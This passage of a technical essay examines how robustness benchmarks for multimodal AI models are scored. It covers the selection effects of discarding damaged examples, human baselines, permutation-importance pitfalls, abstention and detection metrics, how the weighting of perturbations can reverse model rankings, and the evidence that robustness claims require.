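When both are scored against the old answers, the better model seems to lose 65 points, while the model that ignores the video seems perfectly robust and finishes ahead. In a pooled test like RAVEN's, scoring swapped videos this way would favour any model that neglects the video.

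Kang and colleagues leave swaps out of SCEVAL's main test because a swapped clip is no longer the same example. Al Nazi and colleagues keep them and have people relabel the correct answer. Their benchmark uses 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a guitar, that people can recognize about equally well from video, sound or text. Two annotators identify the subject of each stream separately, then choose the answer with the most support. If the evidence is tied or contradictory, they choose the option to abstain. A third annotator settles disagreements.

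By this procedure, abstaining is correct for about 98% of items with all three streams replaced, but for at most 4% with two replaced. If the visual stream showed a dog, the audio contained a bell and the text described a guitar, the annotators would usually still accept the answer that matched the one original stream. This is probably because the answer options always include that answer and often include none that fits the replacements. The second figure is debatable, because a user who asked the same question without options might prefer to be told that the streams disagree.

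### What happens when testers discard unusable examples?

Damage that only weakens a stream should leave the answer unchanged until the evidence disappears. To find that point, Kang and colleagues had at least two annotators judge each of SCEVAL's 19,944 damaged pictures and soundtracks. The annotators agreed on 88.7% of them before a senior colleague settled the rest. In the end, 80.5% passed as interpretable, but the share fell steeply with severity:

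- Severity 10: 95.6%
- Severity 30: 87.1%
- Severity 50: 75.3%
- Severity 70: 63.9%

Removing the failures is sensible, since nobody should expect a model to read a picture that people cannot. But the examples that remain may be easier than the original set. Suppose a model answers 90% of 60 easy questions and 50% of 40 hard ones, which gives a clean accuracy of 74%. Heavy damage makes 30 of the hard examples unusable, and the tester discards them. On the other 70, the damage lowers the model's accuracy by 4 points:

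(60 × 86% + 10 × 46%)/70 = 80.3%

The model's clean accuracy on the same 70 questions is 84.3%, so the damage lowers its accuracy by 4 points, although the model seems to gain 6 points when the comparison isn't matched.

One apparent gain in SCEVAL's joint tests is Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 84.2% on clean inputs to 87.3% with moderate visual noise and half the sound muted. Because a selection effect could explain such gains, Kang and colleagues restrict any claim of improvement from damage to six operations with few rejections, which they say are free of this effect.

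Discarding examples could distort even those six. If a tester discards a share r of the examples, and the model had answered all the discarded ones wrongly, its accuracy rises from A to A/(1 − r) without any real improvement. Annotators rejected 4.7% of the most heavily clipped soundtracks, which could raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to as much as 88.3%. Its apparent gain from clipping is 2.0 points, so the rejections could explain all of it.

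Kang and colleagues define the drop in accuracy on matched examples and say they never compare unmatched sets. But in their main table, they subtract every score on damaged inputs from the clean accuracy on all 273 questions.

Discarding answers can have a similar effect. SCEVAL's accuracy figures leave out refusals and unreadable responses, so a model that refused the hardest damaged questions would appear more accurate than one that answered them incorrectly. This risk is small in the joint tests because every model gave a usable answer for at least 254 of the 273 examples.

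### The blind answer check and the excess drop

An interpretable picture may still not show what the question asks about, so Kang and colleagues added a second check for the most harmful conditions. An annotator first answers the question from the damaged input without knowing the reference answer. Once the annotator's answer is final, they see the reference answer and judge whether it is still defensible. No annotator sees two versions of the same example, so they can't use a clean version to fill in what is missing from the damaged one.

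The check sorts damaged inputs into three groups: those that people can answer and whose reference answer still holds, those that are interpretable but no longer support the reference answer, and those that are uninterpretable. Only the first group counts towards the next measure:

excess drop = model drop − human drop

The first two columns of figures below cover all the inputs in the check, and the last three cover only the first group.

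| Most harmful condition | Human accuracy (%) | Reference still valid (%) | Model drop (points) | Human drop (points) | Excess drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.7 | 99.3 | – | – | – |
| Text | 90.5 | 94.7 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| Vision | 87.3 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Sound | 89.6 | 95.1 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Text and vision | 80.4 | 88.5 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| All three | 76.2 | 84.8 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

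The models lose between 5.5 and 10.9 points more than people do, and all five confidence intervals lie above zero. This is good evidence that the damage affects models more than it affects people on inputs that people can still use.

The check was necessary because the reference answer no longer held for 15.2% of the audited examples when all three inputs were damaged. In this condition, a flawless model could therefore lose about 15 points, which is more than the largest raw drop among the four models in the joint tests (11.1 points).

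However, the size of the excess drop depends heavily on the filter. Before filtering, human accuracy fell by 20.5 points in the hardest condition, from 96.7% to 76.2%. After filtering, the human drop was 4.6 points. The two figures come from different sets of examples, but they differ so much that, without the filter, people might have lost more accuracy than the models.

Part of the reduction is legitimate, because the filter removes examples with wrong reference answers. But it also keeps only inputs that people could answer, which makes the human drop small almost by design, and there is no similar selection for the models. The excess drop is therefore a fair measure of whether models fail on inputs that people can handle, but not of whether they handle damaged inputs worse than people in general.

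The model drop of 15.5 points is also hard to trace, since it exceeds the raw drop of each of the four models in the joint tests. Matching each damaged example with its own clean version could have raised it, or the average could include other models.

### Could the model simply be unfamiliar with such inputs?

Even when the reference answer is valid, a model's score may drop because the perturbed input is unlike anything in its training data, rather than because the model normally relies on the damaged stream.

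Statisticians face the same problem when they measure how much a model depends on one column of a table. A common method is to shuffle that column across the rows and see how much the predictions worsen, much as testers shuffle soundtracks across clips. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that the result can be highly misleading when the columns are related. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling one of them produces pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to cases absent from its training data.

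The effect appears in simulated data, where the true importance of each feature is known. Five features had equal influence on the outcome, but two were strongly correlated (0.9). Random forests and neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

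In a simpler simulation, the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ tends to be high when x₁ is high, so nearly all the training points lie along a diagonal. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into corners with almost no training data. There, each tree in the random forest bases its prediction on training points from one end of the diagonal or the other. The predictions change, so x₂ looks important even though it has no influence on the outcome.

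Sound and picture are related in training clips, so a model trained on cups that clink may behave erratically when a cup is paired with a bark, even if it hardly uses the sound in ordinary kitchen clips. The model does answer the mismatched clip wrongly, but that error is weak evidence of what it does with intact recordings.

### Do realistic replacements and human baselines solve this?

Testers can respond by choosing replacements that fit the scene. Hooker and Mentch similarly recommend drawing a feature's new value from those that plausibly occur alongside the other features. With a similar aim, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) restricts shuffling to keep the new data closer to the original.

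Realistic replacements do reduce the strangeness, but they also preserve some of the information that the tester wanted to remove. For a linear model with normally distributed features, the results of Hooker and Mentch imply

importance with realistic replacement = (1 − ρ²) × importance with random replacement

where ρ is the correlation between the feature and one other. At ρ = 0.9, the measured importance falls to 19% of its former value, although the model uses the feature exactly as before. If a tester replaces one kitchen soundtrack with another, a small drop may likewise mean that the new sound provided the same clues. It would not prove that the model ignores sound.

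Another remedy is to train a new model without the feature. This takes a lot of compute for a large language model, and it measures something different, which is how much the feature can add beyond what a model can learn without it. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between shuffling a feature and excluding it, and notes that which is better for a given purpose may be debatable.

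The objection is also weaker for some multimodal inputs than for pregnant men. Zverev and colleagues re-examined VGGSound and found that unrelated sound is common in ordinary video. The training data for a model that learns from such video therefore probably includes many clips with music or speech that doesn't match the picture. Extreme visual noise, or video paired with motion data from another person's wrist, is likely to be much rarer in training.

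Human baselines can show that an input is still answerable, but not that it is familiar to the model. People have years of practice with dark rooms and noisy streets, and a model may have little. A picture covered in heavy grain can be clear to a person and still unlike the model's training images, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the excess drop on SCEVAL. Kang and colleagues argue that the drops measure "structural fragility rather than distribution shift" because SCEVAL keeps every stream present and interpretable, but keeping the streams interpretable does not rule out distribution shift.

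The wrong answers are often more informative. A model that is only confused by the strange input should spread its errors over the wrong options, while one that follows the replacement stream should tend to give the answer that stream supports. The SetCon model, for example, named the activity in the replacement motion data in 59% of cases, which confusion alone would be very unlikely to produce. Testers can also include a control that is equally strange but leaves the correct answer unchanged, as Xu and colleagues did when they exchanged windows of sound and picture together.

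The objection matters more for some claims than for others. Someone who wants to use a model on a noisy street needs to know that it fails there, whatever the cause. A tester, though, has to know the cause before concluding from the failure that the model relies on sound.

### Scoring by accuracy

Accuracy is the natural measure when each perturbed input has one defensible answer. When the perturbation removes the evidence needed to answer, accuracy cannot credit a model for saying so, and SCEVAL's prompt still requires an answer.

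The answer options affect the score too. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed them for two versions of Qwen3-Omni, accuracy fell by 25 points on intact inputs and by over 60 points on inputs with two streams replaced. In SCEVAL, removing the options increased the drops from damage by 1.5 to 2.8 points. A multiple-choice score can therefore make a model look more robust than it would be in conversation.

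### Scoring by abstention

When the correct response to some questions is "I cannot tell", testers need to score answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because a model that always declines gets every unanswerable question right. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) includes this strategy as a baseline, along with never declining, which gets none of them right. Its benchmark has 2,079 questions about images and documents, roughly half of them unanswerable. A question counts as unanswerable if the evidence is missing or supports several answers equally well. This definition would also cover many cases of swapped modalities.

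The results depend strongly on the instructions. On one part of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.2% of the unanswerable questions when it was allowed to abstain but not explicitly prompted to. An instruction that described consequences for wrong answers raised this to 41.7%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (60.7% and 59.7%). The first figure was low mostly because the model tended to answer anyway, not because it couldn't recognize missing evidence. Adding a second agent to check the answers raised the share of correct refusals to 82.9% even without the stronger instruction, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions to 38.2%.

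A model can answer ordinary questions accurately and still fail to decline when it should. In *AQUA-Bench* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni identified animal sounds with 96.4% accuracy, but when the correct animal was missing from the options, it recognized this in only 20.5% of cases. When the options were obviously irrelevant, such as "happy" for an animal, it recognized the problem in 83.6% of cases. The model apparently detects absurd options more readily than plausible ones that don't match the sound.

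Scoring can reverse the ranking of two models. In one setting of the benchmark by Al Nazi and colleagues, Video-LLaMA2 scores 68.2% and Gemini 2.0 scores 51.9% with two streams replaced. With all three streams replaced, Video-LLaMA2 falls to 16.1% and Gemini rises to 81.8%. Gemini declines to answer far more often, which lowers its accuracy when one stream supports an answer and raises it when none does.

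A single summary figure can hide whether a model abstains too often or too rarely. Al Nazi and colleagues average the gap between the model's and the annotators' abstention rates over zero, one, two and three replaced streams. In the same setting, the average is about 21 points for Gemini 2.0 and 22 for Video-LLaMA2, although one abstains too readily and the other hardly ever abstains.

Pairing the questions gives a stricter score. *Dr. No* (2026) reports "dual accuracy", which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable version of a question and declines the unsolvable one. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. A model that is right on 80% of each kind could have a dual accuracy anywhere from 60% to 80%, so the paired score can't be worked out from the two separate scores.

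### Scoring by detection

A tester can also ask directly whether an input is faulty. The share of faulty inputs that the model flags is its hit rate (H), and the share of intact inputs that it flags is its false-alarm rate (F). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for separating a model's ability to tell the two apart from its readiness to raise an alarm:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

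c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter threshold for flagging anything. The next table compares two hypothetical models.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

Model A catches more faults, but only because it flags most inputs. Model B is better at telling faulty clips from intact ones, yet a test with only faulty clips would rank Model A higher. Wen and colleagues tested both original clips and versions with shifted soundtracks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers give a d′ of only about 0.6 because it also flagged 45% of the intact clips.

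The measure d′ becomes hard to interpret when hit or false-alarm rates are close to 0% or 100%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when every model has a hit rate close to 100%, differences in d′ come from false alarms alone and may reflect caution instead of better discrimination. Subtler faults would lower the hit rates and make the comparison informative again. For models that flag almost nothing, such as Qwen3-Omni on shifted sound, d′ depends mostly on how the tester corrects for rates of zero, so the raw counts are safer to report.

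## How does the choice of perturbations limit what a robustness result can claim?

A test covers only the perturbations its designers chose, even if its reference answers are valid and its score is suitable. The designers decide which kinds of damage to include, how strong to make each one and how often to apply it. These choices can determine which model looks more robust.

### How the mix can reverse a ranking

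Suppose a tester measures these accuracy drops, in points, for two invented models:

| Model | Noise | Reversal | Swap | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 30 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

B does better when noise and swaps have equal weight, but A does if the mix is mostly noise. If w is the share of swaps, A's average drop is 2 + 28w, so A has the smaller drop when swaps make up less than 8/28 of the mix, or about 29%.

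RAVEN's two lists of perturbations fall on either side of this threshold. Under the uniform draws assumed earlier, the procedure alters 39 of every 64 audio-video examples. With the list in Algorithm 1, 15 of those 39 contain a swap (38%), compared with 8 (21%) with the list in the paper's main text. If model A lost 30 points on each example with a swap and 2 on each other altered example, B would rank first under Algorithm 1 and A would rank first under the main-text list.

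Real models can differ in the same way. The next table uses scores that Kang and colleagues report for five kinds of picture damage in SCEVAL, all at severity 70 and with few discarded examples. A negative drop means the score rose.

| Model | Noise | Lower resolution | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Overexposure | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6 | −0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 2.2 |
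| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The means are practically tied, although Gemini loses about three times as much under noise. Doubling the weight of noise changes them to 3.6 and 2.5, which makes Qwen look clearly more robust. (Gemini is still the more accurate model in all five conditions, so the weights affect only the comparison of drops.)

Even when all perturbations have equal weight, an average robustness score depends on how the tester divides damage into types. LIBERO-MOR, the robot-arm benchmark by Chen and colleagues, gives each of its 22 perturbations the same weight. Ten affect the camera images and two affect the robot's surroundings, so vision counts five times as much as surroundings. With these weights, the seven models keep an average of 57.8% of their original success rate. Giving each of the five groups of perturbations the same weight would raise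 this to 60.1%.

Close rankings are especially sensitive to how the perturbations are weighted. On LIBERO-MOR, TBD-VLA keeps 62.3% of its success rate and CogACT 62.1%, but CogACT is far more robust to missing position readings. Raising the weight of that fault from 4.5% to 6% would put CogACT ahead. Chen and colleagues describe the overall score as a summary of one specified mixture of perturbations and also publish results for each perturbation, so readers can apply weights that suit their own setting. A ranking is independent of the weights only if one model does at least as well as the other under every perturbation.

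### Training on the perturbations used in the test

A model can also score well because it was trained on the same kinds of damage that the test uses. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion consistently beat people on that distortion, but the training did not generally help with others.

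In the most striking failure, a network trained on images with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on images with the other, though the two look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all the distortions they had trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

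Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied when such training does help. They developed a measure of how similar the alterations used in training are to the damage used in a test, and found that models performed better when the two were more similar. Several recent training methods had greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of artificially damaged pictures, but helped significantly less on damage that looked different from ImageNet-C's. A benchmark score can therefore overstate the robustness a training method provides when its alterations resemble the test damage, even if nobody copied them from the benchmark.

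RAVEN's overlap is more direct, since its third training stage and its mismatch test use perturbations from the same appendix. Its small drop is therefore evidence about how it handles familiar perturbations in new clips, and provides little evidence about how it would handle a delayed soundtrack or a rotated wrist sensor. Biswas and colleagues compared RAVEN with the official releases of other models, which had not received this extra training. The overlap cannot explain RAVEN's whole lead, however, because the two-stage version was already ahead.

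A stricter test would repeat the third stage without swaps and then measure accuracy on swapped clips. Separating the effects of RAVEN's design and its training would also require training a competing model on the same perturbed examples.

### Does robustness transfer better in multimodal models?

The networks in the 2018 study were trained on a small set of labelled pictures. Current multimodal models start with much broader training, so the near-total failure to transfer may not apply to them. Results from earlier sections suggest that some transfer occurs but is hard to predict. Training on THUD's shifted soundtracks improved Qwen3-Omni's timing judgments on other videos but barely improved its detection of muted or swapped sound. In MMA-Bench, training on swapped soundtracks made Qwen2.5-Omni-7B much less vulnerable to false captions when answering questions about the picture, but it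 still failed to detect silence.

The input streams available to a multimodal model can also change between training and use, which has no direct equivalent for a model that only sees pictures. For example, a model trained on sound, video and motion data may run on a phone whose owner has no wrist sensor. McKinzie, Shankar and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Robustness in Multimodal Learning under Train-Test Modality Mismatch*. They found weaknesses in common training methods, and two changes to those methods improved robustness by a factor of 1.5 to 4 on three datasets. A test that always supplies every stream, however damaged, cannot show how well a model performs when one is missing.

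### Artificial damage and natural recordings

All the perturbations discussed so far in this section are synthetic. Software adds the damage to an intact recording or simulation, so each damaged clip can be compared directly with its original. A natural shift occurs in the recordings themselves, such as a move from quiet kitchens to busy streets. Street clips differ from kitchen clips in subjects, lighting and speakers as well as noise, so a lower score on them is harder to attribute to one cause.

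Natural damage has structure that simple edits lack. When wind reaches a phone's microphone, the phone may then suppress the noise and compress the sound, whereas a tester usually adds noise to the finished file. People also raise their voices in traffic, which adding traffic noise to a quiet recording doesn't reproduce.

Biswas and colleagues' perturbations poorly imitate two of the realistic faults the paper says they simulate, a covered microphone and misaligned sensor logging. Covering a microphone mainly muffles the sound, and adding hiss does not reproduce that. No operation in Algorithm 1 shifts one stream in time relative to another, as misaligned logging would.

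The easiest perturbation to generate may not be the one that matters most. In Um and colleagues' study of wristband data, rotating the training data helped, but adding jitter did not.

Testers can keep some advantages of both approaches by recording the same event on two devices at once, such as a good microphone on the table and a phone in a pocket. The two soundtracks form a matched pair, and the damage in the poorer one is real. This would not cover every difference between a laboratory and a street, but it would test the effect of a covered microphone better than Gaussian noise does.

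### Should a robustness score include swaps?

RAVEN's Algorithm 1 mixes swaps with other perturbations, while SCEVAL tests swaps separately because they change the example. Either approach is defensible if the robustness claim matches how swaps were tested.

Including swaps makes sense for a system that will encounter dubbed clips or wrongly paired files. A score such as RAVEN's can then support a claim about average accuracy on a mix of weakened and contradictory inputs, provided that the tester publishes the mix and the reference answers fit the altered clips. The average cannot show whether a model handled the contradictory inputs well or did poorly on them and made up for it on the weakened ones.

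SCEVAL's main results leave out swaps, which makes the score easier to interpret. They can support a claim about whether a model still finds the original answer when the evidence for it is weaker, but not about what the model does when picture and sound support different answers. A model that always follows the picture could therefore still do well.

SCEVAL's separate swap test addresses that question, but its summary figures are hard to use. Kang and colleagues report that answers followed the text in 66.7% of mismatched cases, the picture in 81.2% and the sound in 82.0%. These rates add up to about 230%, so they cannot be how often answers followed each input when all three conflicted.

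Besides swaps, Kang and colleagues left out light image compression, mild echo and small colour changes, because a competent model should be able to ignore them. That is sensible in a test designed to expose weaknesses, but it makes SCEVAL's average drop in performance a poor estimate of the drop users would see in everyday conditions, where mild damage is common.

### Average and worst-case performance

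Random perturbations measure how a model performs on typical draws. If a noise pattern makes the model fail but occurs only once in 10,000 draws, a test with 300 draws has a 97% chance of missing it. Such a rare failure barely affects the average, but someone who wants the model to fail can search for the pattern. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimize their perturbations to cause errors, and they treat the failures they found as a lower bound on how sensitive the models could be.

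They do report a limited check on random variation, which compares mean accuracy over the random versions of an operation with accuracy on the worst version. The gap is at most 2.6 points in the published cases. This suggests that mean accuracy is fairly stable, but doesn't show that the answers to individual questions are.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in each of three versions, so the gap between the mean and the worst version is zero. If it always fails on the same 30 questions, it answers 70 correctly in all three versions. If each version causes errors on a different 30, it answers only 10 correctly in all three. A worst-case score has to count a question as correct only when the model answers it correctly under every perturbation considered:

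worst-case accuracy = questions answered correctly under every allowed perturbation / all questions

A deliberate search can find more failures than random sampling, but even if it finds none, it may have missed a perturbation that causes one. To guarantee robustness, the tester has to check every allowed perturbation or prove that none can change the answer.

Testing every possible version is realistic for some perturbations. A stream has only one reversed version. Shifting a soundtrack by up to two seconds in either direction, in steps of 10 milliseconds, gives 401 versions, including the original. Noise is far harder to test completely, because ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second contain 160,000 values that can all change independently. Even a complete test's results would apply only to the clips tested.

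An average can also hide failures that the test found. In LIBERO-MOR, the model π0.5 has the best overall result, keeping 64.6% of its original success rate. Under motion blur, it keeps 67.0% at the mildest level, 35.6% at the middle level and 0.5% at the strongest. OpenVLA-OFT keeps 52.6% overall but only 0.5% when the instruction contains a single distracting clause, the mildest version of that perturbation. Reporting the lowest score for each perturbation would reveal both failures, though it would not be a worst-case guarantee.

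### Why severities are not comparable across streams

A severity number has a clear meaning only within one operation. In SCEVAL, 70 can mean visual noise with σ = 90, a doubling of brightness or the loss of 70% of a question's words. Kang and colleagues nevertheless add the severities of text, vision and sound into a "total corruption budget" when they plot the results of joint damage. Two combinations for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus show the problem, since both have a budget of 100:

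| Words missing | Visual noise | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | σ = 90 | 10.6 |
| 70% | σ = 40 | 3.3 |

The same difficulty affects their comparison of how fast accuracy falls as severity rises. They fit a straight line for each stream and find that accuracy falls fastest for text in all 14 models. For Gemini 3 Flash, it falls by 0.16 points per unit of severity for text and 0.04 for vision. But the vision figure averages noise with six mostly milder operations, and a straight line fitted to noise alone falls by 0.18 points per unit, which is steeper than the average for text. Which stream seems most fragile therefore depends on which operations are averaged together and on how the tester numbers the severity levels.

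Severity labels are also hard to compare between studies. The strongest image noise in LIBERO-MOR has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a normalized scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, this is about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale, slightly less than the mildest noise in SCEVAL, which has a standard deviation of 15.

Severity levels sometimes differ in the type of fault as well as the amount. For missing position readings, LIBERO-MOR's mildest level replaces 10% of the readings with the previous value, the middle level replaces half with zero, and the strongest replaces all of them with zero. A model that fails at the middle level could be reacting to the zeros rather than to the larger share of missing readings.

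One solution is to set the levels by their effect on people, for example by choosing the noise in each stream that lowers human accuracy by five points. Geirhos and colleagues collected suitable data for images by measuring how human accuracy fell as distortions became stronger, usually across seven or eight levels. This works less well for motion data, which people can't readily interpret. A tester could instead set severity by how rare an error is, for example by using the sensor error that only one recording in 20 exceeds.

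### What evidence does each claim need?

The next table lists the evidence needed for four common claims, along with results that are too weak to support them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Too weak on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The model tolerates noise. | Clean and noisy versions of the same questions, with answers that people can still determine; separate scores for several kinds and levels of noise, including a kind absent from training | A small average drop on the noise used in training |
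| The model uses the order of events. | Forward and reversed clips with their own reference answers, scored in pairs, on questions that depend on order | Unchanged accuracy when clips run backwards |
| The model detects conflicts between streams. | Intact and conflicting clips, a direct question about the conflict, and both hit and false-alarm rates; at least one kind of conflict absent from training | Correct answers to ordinary questions after a swap |
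| The model works in deployment. | Recordings from the intended devices, places and users, with faults weighted by how often they occur; separate results for rare faults with serious consequences | A high average on artificial perturbations |
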